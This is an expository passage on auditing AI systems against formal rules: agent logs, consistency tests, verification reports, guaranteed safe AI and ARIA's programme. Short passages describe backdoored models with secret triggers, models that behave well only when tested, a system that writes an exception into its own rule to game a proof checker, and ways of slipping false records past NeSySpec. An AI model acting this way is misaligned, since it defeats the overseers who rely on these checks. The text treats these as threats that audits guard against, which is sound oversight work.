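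In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) test generated checks before using them. A language model writes the checks for a task and, separately, a description of which tool calls the manual allows in which state. A solver then searches logs of up to 16 calls for one that passes the checks but breaks the description, and for one that fits the description but fails a single check. Finding either means there is a mistake in the checks or the description. Of 703 generated test cases, 285 survived this process and a final human review. In that review, the researchers found no case where the checks and the description contained the same mistake.

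Six models failed a total of 10,895 checks on these cases. In 76% of these failures, the agent had left out a call that the manual required or that another step depended on. An audit that looked only for forbidden actions would miss most of the failures.

A log can show that an agent broke a rule only if the conversation reached a situation in which the rule applied. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, trained a small language model to play customers of a flight-booking agent with 20 rules. Fixed code checked the conversations for violations. With the same agent, a prepared set of conversations exposed violations of one rule (5%), while the trained auditors exposed violations of eleven (55%). A log without violations from scripted conversations is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows its rules.

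### Whether a model's answers agree with each other

An auditor can test a language model's logical consistency without knowing the correct answers, because the specification consists of relations between answers. If the model labels "Every passenger who was denied boarding is due a refund" and "Ms Lee was denied boarding" as true, it should also label "Ms Lee is due a refund" as true. It should never label both a statement and its negation as true.

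One simple way to test the second requirement is to ask the model, in separate prompts, whether it can verify an answer and whether it can refute the same answer, as in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025).

| Can verify | Can refute | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The model treats the answer as true |
| no | yes | The model treats the answer as false |
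| no | no | The model does not know |
| yes | yes | The model contradicts itself |

The violation rate is the share of questions that fall in the last row. For rules of the form "if A, then B", the auditor should count only the cases in which the model answers yes to A. If it answers yes to A in 80 cases and no to B in 12 of those, the violation rate is 15%. A model that always answers no would break none of these rules, but it would fail when asked about both a statement and its negation, since exactly one should get a yes. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so the auditor has to repeat each question and report how much the rate varies.

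Developers can train a model on such relations by using its probabilities for "yes" and "no" in a rule loss like semantic loss. To find out whether the model learned the relation or only the trained answers, they need to test it on facts that were not in the training data. If training used rules about refunds for denied boarding, for example, the test could use baggage claims or another airline. A lower violation rate on the new facts is an improvement only if accuracy does not fall and the model still outputs "yes" for A about as often as before. Otherwise, the model may have learned to avoid the condition, as in the experiments with upside-down nines.

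Language models can give consistent answers that are all wrong. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), models consistently explained rules about who may access a computer system but failed to rebuild equivalent rules. A small difference in such rules can give people access they should not have.

### Rules that resist checking

Hong and colleagues examined 126 rules, of which 33 could probably not be enforced by code. Some of the 33 concern tone, such as staying neutral, some set the order of topics in a conversation, and some forbid the agent to make up information. The rest depend on common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and people can disagree about what counts as asking. A programmer could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the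 word "compensation", which is easy to check but would turn away most customers with a fair claim.

Mishra and colleagues had the same difficulty with 4 of their 20 rules, including the one about explicit confirmation. During training, they used a language model to judge these four. An auditor who does this should report the judged rules separately from those that code can decide, because the judge has its own error rate.

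The terms "harmful" and "private" are even harder to define. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the privacy rule behind a benchmark for sales agents and found two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead was qualified. Under the benchmark's labels, the agent should refuse one as a breach of privacy and answer the other. No single rule fits both labels, so someone would have to decide what "private" means before a solver could help.

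Even when a rule is precise, an auditor can check it only against what was recorded. A log may show that the refund agent called issue_refund and that the call succeeded. It does not show whether the money reached the passenger, or what a second system did with the data afterwards, unless those systems keep logs that the auditor can read. The log also does not contain the agent's reasons. An agent that refuses a refund because it applied the policy gets the same verdict as one that refuses every request from that customer, if both made the same calls and gave the same answer.

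## Reporting the audit and using it for oversight

An official deciding whether the driving network may go on public roads needs to know how the auditors reached their conclusion and what the audit left out. Auditors could write "the network satisfies its specification" after testing a few hundred frames, after proving the rules for small regions, or because a final layer edits the network's outputs.

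### A report for the driving network

For each rule, the report should give the verdict and how the auditors reached it, the inputs they covered, their evidence for what the symbols mean, and the cases they could not decide. The table shows such a report for an invented audit of four rules.

| Rule | Verdict | Kind | Inputs covered | Evidence for the symbols | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
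| If a pedestrian is crossing ahead, the car does not go | Broken in 2 of 600 frames | Measured | Independent frames from one city, in dry daylight | Two people labelled every frame | 25 more frames on which the labellers disagreed |
| If the car's own light is red, the car does not go | Holds in 140 regions, broken in 22 | Proved, or refuted by a counterexample | 200 regions, each with all images within 1/255 of a daylight frame | A person confirmed the red light in each original frame | 38 regions where the verifier ran out of time |
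| A signal is never red and green at once | Holds | Enforced by a constraint layer | Every input | The network's own outputs, which missed 70 of 1,000 labelled red lights | None |
| The car makes way for an ambulance on a call | No verdict | None | No frame showed an ambulance | None | All cases |

The violation rate for pedestrians is 0.3%, and the method behind the 3/n bound gives an upper limit of about 1%. At that limit, a car that meets 200 crossing pedestrians a day could break the rule twice a day, so the official may well refuse permission. The red-light rule holds in 70% to 89% of the regions, depending on the 38 undecided ones. The rule about signals has the clearest verdict but gives the official the least assurance, because the layer can't correct the 7% of red lights that the network misses.

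The report doesn't cover night or rain, so the official could limit any permission to dry daylight. If engineers retrain the network, the verdicts on pedestrians and red lights no longer apply. The verdict on signals still holds as long as the layer stays in place, but someone has to count the missed red lights again. The auditors should also state the cut-off for "go", the version of the rules, the verifier and its time limit, and a digital fingerprint of the network file.

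### NeSySpec's reports on aircraft

NeSySpec, which audits aircraft data, already produces reports with several of these parts. It uses a Logic Tensor Network to check declared data records rather than to check another neural network.

Basciano and colleagues took one record from the 16 aircraft types held out of training, for a narrow-body jet with a take-off mass of 68,000 kg, and lowered the total thrust from 192.2 to 160.2 kilonewtons. The table shows four of the verdicts.

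| Relation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust to weight | Violated | The ratio is 0.240, and the learned range is 0.278 to 0.332 |
| Range | Violated | The declared 5,750 km is below the learned limit of 5,830 km |
| Thrust per engine | Held | The lower value is still within the learned range |
| Stall speed | Masked | The record gives no stall speed |

NeSySpec could check 10 of the 11 constraints that apply to this type of aircraft. It then varied one field at a time and found that changing the thrust alone would bring the record's overall score below the alarm threshold. The thrust it proposed, 204.6 kilonewtons, was about 6% too high. The violated range constraint was a false alarm, since the record also violated it before the edit. False alarms like this one made up 7.4% of all checks on records without errors.

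NeSySpec identified the violated constraint more often than the classical method (94.2% against 79.5%). But 50% to 85% of its lead over classical and solver-based methods came from 16 records in which those methods found no fault. On the other 140 records, it did about as well as they did. All the errors were artificial, and the researchers had enlarged many of them until a separate checker flagged them. For errors chosen without that checker, NeSySpec's top-ranked constraint involved the altered field in 78.6% of records.

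Basciano and colleagues also found that a dishonest supplier could get 96.4% of false values past the main verdict by leaving out up to two fields, because a missing field masks every constraint that uses it. An extra alert for missing fields that similar records usually include reduced this to 72.9%.

The masked verdict and the count of checkable constraints apply directly to audits of models. A developer who supplies no night-time frames will have no night-time violations, so the report has to list the missing evidence as prominently as the violations. Locating the fault is harder than it was for the aircraft, whose thrust appears in several relations that can be checked against each other. If the driving network returns 0.9 for a pedestrian and 0.8 for go, lowering either value would satisfy the rule, and only someone who looks at the frame can tell which one is wrong.

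Auditors of models should not copy NeSySpec's learned tolerances. During training, more than half of its ranges came to extend beyond the values in the training fleet, even after the researchers had added a margin. If auditors let the limits of a safety rule adapt to a network's past behaviour, they would excuse its recurring faults.

### Verification, traceability and correction

Guo and colleagues propose a broader framework, based on a review of 150 papers. They rate five families of systems on whether each allows *verification* (a formal proof that the system follows a rule), *traceability* (a log of the reasoning behind each decision) and *correction* (a repair without full retraining).

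| Design | Example | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network extracts concepts, and rules or a simple classifier decide | Concept bottleneck models | Low | High | High |
| Training includes logical rules | Logic Tensor Networks | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A logic program processes network outputs | DeepProbLog, Scallop | Medium | High | Medium |
| A network suggests steps, and a solver checks them | AlphaGeometry | High | High | Low |
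| A language model consults a graph of facts | GreaseLM | Low | High | High |

The questions are more useful than the ratings. Guo and colleagues define verification as proof, but they give Logic Tensor Networks a "medium" for "soft verification", which means penalising violations during training. In the report above, the verdict for such a network would be "measured". They also write that 99% statistical confidence is not enough where one failure in 100 can injure someone, yet their evidence that formal methods work for autonomous systems includes a drone planner with a 95.2% safety rate.

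The "high" ratings for traceability depend on the system detecting the right concepts. According to Guo and colleagues, an auditor of a system that extracts concepts can trace any error to a wrongly detected concept or a wrong rule. Reasoning shortcuts make this much harder, because the log can contain the wrong concept even when the decision is right. The survey describes such a "faithfulness problem" in its last part, but the ratings don't reflect it.

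It would be useful for the audit report to include a correction test for each violation, in which an investigator sets the network's "pedestrian" value to 1 by hand and runs the decision step again. If the car now stops, the fault lies in detection. Otherwise, it lies in the decision step. Guo and colleagues cite interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation, which suggest that people affected by a government decision may care less about proof than about being able to challenge the decision. The report should therefore state each rule in plain language so that these people can dispute how the auditors interpreted it.

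### Guaranteed safe AI

The verdicts so far concern single frames, but the official ultimately cares whether the car hits anyone, which also depends on the brakes, the weather and other road users. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to such outcomes. The approach requires a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

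Take a car that travels at 13.9 metres a second (50 km/h). The world model could assume that it starts to brake within 0.5 seconds of detecting a pedestrian and slows by at least 5 metres per second squared. The specification is that it must not reach an occupied crossing. The car then stops within

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 26 metres

so the specification holds if the car detects every pedestrian on the crossing from at least 26 metres away. No controller can guarantee it for someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, so the specification has to exclude that case or allow it a small probability.

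The braking figure is a worst case with no probability attached, because we may not know how often the car will meet each kind of road surface. Economists call this *Knightian* uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle it alongside ordinary probabilities, such as the chance that the network misses a pedestrian. If that chance is at most 1 in 1,000, so is the chance of breaking the specification each time someone is on the crossing. This guarantee still depends partly on measurement, because the 1 in 1,000 figure comes from labelled frames.

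Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI and its testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in may do worse later if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while modern engineering theory has cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, but bridge engineers have reliable models of steel and loads, and critics dispute whether anyone can build such models for AI.

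### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

ARIA has since changed most of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the required abilities. Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this work went into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also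 considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

The programme has moved away from physical systems as well. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces that a planned second round of physical applications will not go ahead and that the new priority is cybersecurity. One idea is a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. The page also states that AI progress has disproved an original assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists both closed and active theory projects. The programme also partly funded the work by Capucci and colleagues on quantitative linear logic, which did best in the training experiments described earlier.

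Software is a sensible place to start, because grounding is much less of a problem there than in camera images. ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing so quickly, so the change isn't evidence that guarantees fail in the physical world. But the programme will now provide less evidence about systems like the car.

### Objections and replies

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey that predates the guaranteed safe AI proposal, collects earlier objections to proofs of AI safety. One is that nobody has a complete physical model of the world, so nobody can calculate what an agent's actions will lead to. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can be incomplete as long as it errs on the safe side. This works for brakes, where it is always cautious to assume a lower deceleration. On ice, the car might decelerate at only 1.5 metres per second squared and need about 71 metres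 to stop, so the model has to include ice or the car has to stay off it. But for an AI that advises a government, it is hard to say which simplification would be cautious.

Ammann adds a second safeguard, a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model while the system is running. If the car slows at only 3 metres per second squared when the model assumes at least 5, the monitor could switch to a backup controller that drives more slowly. By then the car may be too close to stop, so monitoring reduces the danger of a wrong model but doesn't remove it.

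Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally. They suggest using definitions for particular settings, or several specifications at once, and they want society to decide how much risk is acceptable. A collision is easy enough to define, but "private" and "harmful" were already a problem in the rules for language models. Using several disputed definitions at once doesn't settle which of them is right.

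*Proofs do not scale.* *On Controllability of AI* quotes the view that many verification problems for AI systems are probably undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. Engineers, however, need a proof for only one system, and can choose a design that makes it easier. They can also search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For a car at speed v and distance d from the stop line, take

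B = v² / (2a) − d

B is the distance the car needs to stop if it decelerates at rate a, minus the distance it has left. If the car actually decelerates at rate b, B changes at the rate v(1 − b/a), which is never positive when b is at least a. A car that starts braking this hard while B is 0 or less therefore can't cross the line. Checking this takes one line of calculus, but finding a similar function for a neural controller may take a long search, which Ammann proposes to leave to AI.

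*A proof is not about the physical machine.* The same survey quotes the argument that deductive proof applies to an algorithm as a logical structure, but not to the program a computer runs. Ammann's best counterexample is HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This shows that proofs can make software much safer in practice, but not that they guarantee safety. Dalrymple and colleagues claim only that a system meets its specification relative to the world model.

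Scale now seems the easiest of the four questions to make progress on, because AI can do more of the proving. Better proofs do little to improve world models or definitions of harm.

### When machines write the proofs

Until now, the effort needed to prove something about a system has grown steeply with the system's size. Ammann thinks AI can change that. The programme's tools are meant to let many AI agents search for proofs in parallel, including proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far, while a small, trusted program checks the results.

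For the driving network, more efficient proofs could settle the 38 undecided regions. The red-light rule can hold in at most 178 of the 200 regions, because the other 22 contain counterexamples. More efficient proofs also would not supply frames with ambulances or help the network recognise a red light.

Human work would therefore make up a larger share of an audit. Suppose an audit takes 100 working days: 50 for proofs, 30 for writing and checking the rules, and 20 for labelling frames. If machines reduce the proofs to one day, the audit still takes 51 days. Ammann similarly writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proving becomes easier. A lawyer and an engineer may still disagree about what "go" means, whereas mathematicians had agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries before anyone proved it.

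Dalrymple expects AI systems to find a proof checker harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This holds only if the AI system doesn't control the rule. A system that writes both the rule and the proof could add an exception, like the predicate exceptional(x) discussed earlier, and then prove a statement that allows almost anything. People should therefore approve the rules before the proving starts and approve any later changes. Machines can help with the review by searching for scenes where the rules conflict or allow something nobody intended.

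### How outsiders review frontier models now

Reviews of the most advanced models differ greatly from the table for the driving network. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe, these reviews rely on independent testing and on *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If testers find unsafe behaviour, the developer can correct it or stop the release. But a model could contain a backdoor, a hidden fault that shows only when an input includes a secret trigger, and testers who don't know the trigger may have almost no chance of finding the fault. A model could also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then.

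Nobody can write "this model is safe to release" as a rule about a model's outputs, so someone has to weigh the evidence and decide. A logical audit could contribute narrower findings to that decision, such as whether the logs contain commands that an agent ran on a machine it was not allowed to use, but it could not establish whether a model's aims are acceptable.

Auditors who check a network against logical rules can miss faults too. The auditors of the driving network could estimate how often they miss them by planting faults in a copy of the network, for example by swapping its "pedestrian" and "red light" outputs. They might well miss this swap if they use only the network's own symbols. The report should give the number of faults planted and the number the auditors found.

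Current standards require much less. Guo and colleagues criticise standards including the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for checking processes instead of decisions. European law requires more in some areas. For example, it treats credit scoring as high-risk, and an automated score can count as a decision in its own right if a lender relies on it heavily. Guo and colleagues argue that applicants need reasons such as "your debt exceeds this share of your income", while most research on explaining credit decisions only ranks factors by importance. A written lending rule could supply such a reason directly, provided the lender's system actually applies it.

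Auditors also need access to models. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it can't compel companies to share a model and relies on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

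The access an auditor gets determines which verdicts are possible. An auditor can measure a violation rate by sending inputs to the network and recording the outputs. Running a verifier requires the weights, and confirming that a constraint layer is in place requires inspecting the software the developer actually runs. Ammann's programme aims to find ways to let outsiders check a proof without seeing confidential details, and to show that the proof belongs to the system in use. Today, an auditor who can only send inputs can complete the measured rows of the report but has to rely on the developer's claims for the rest.
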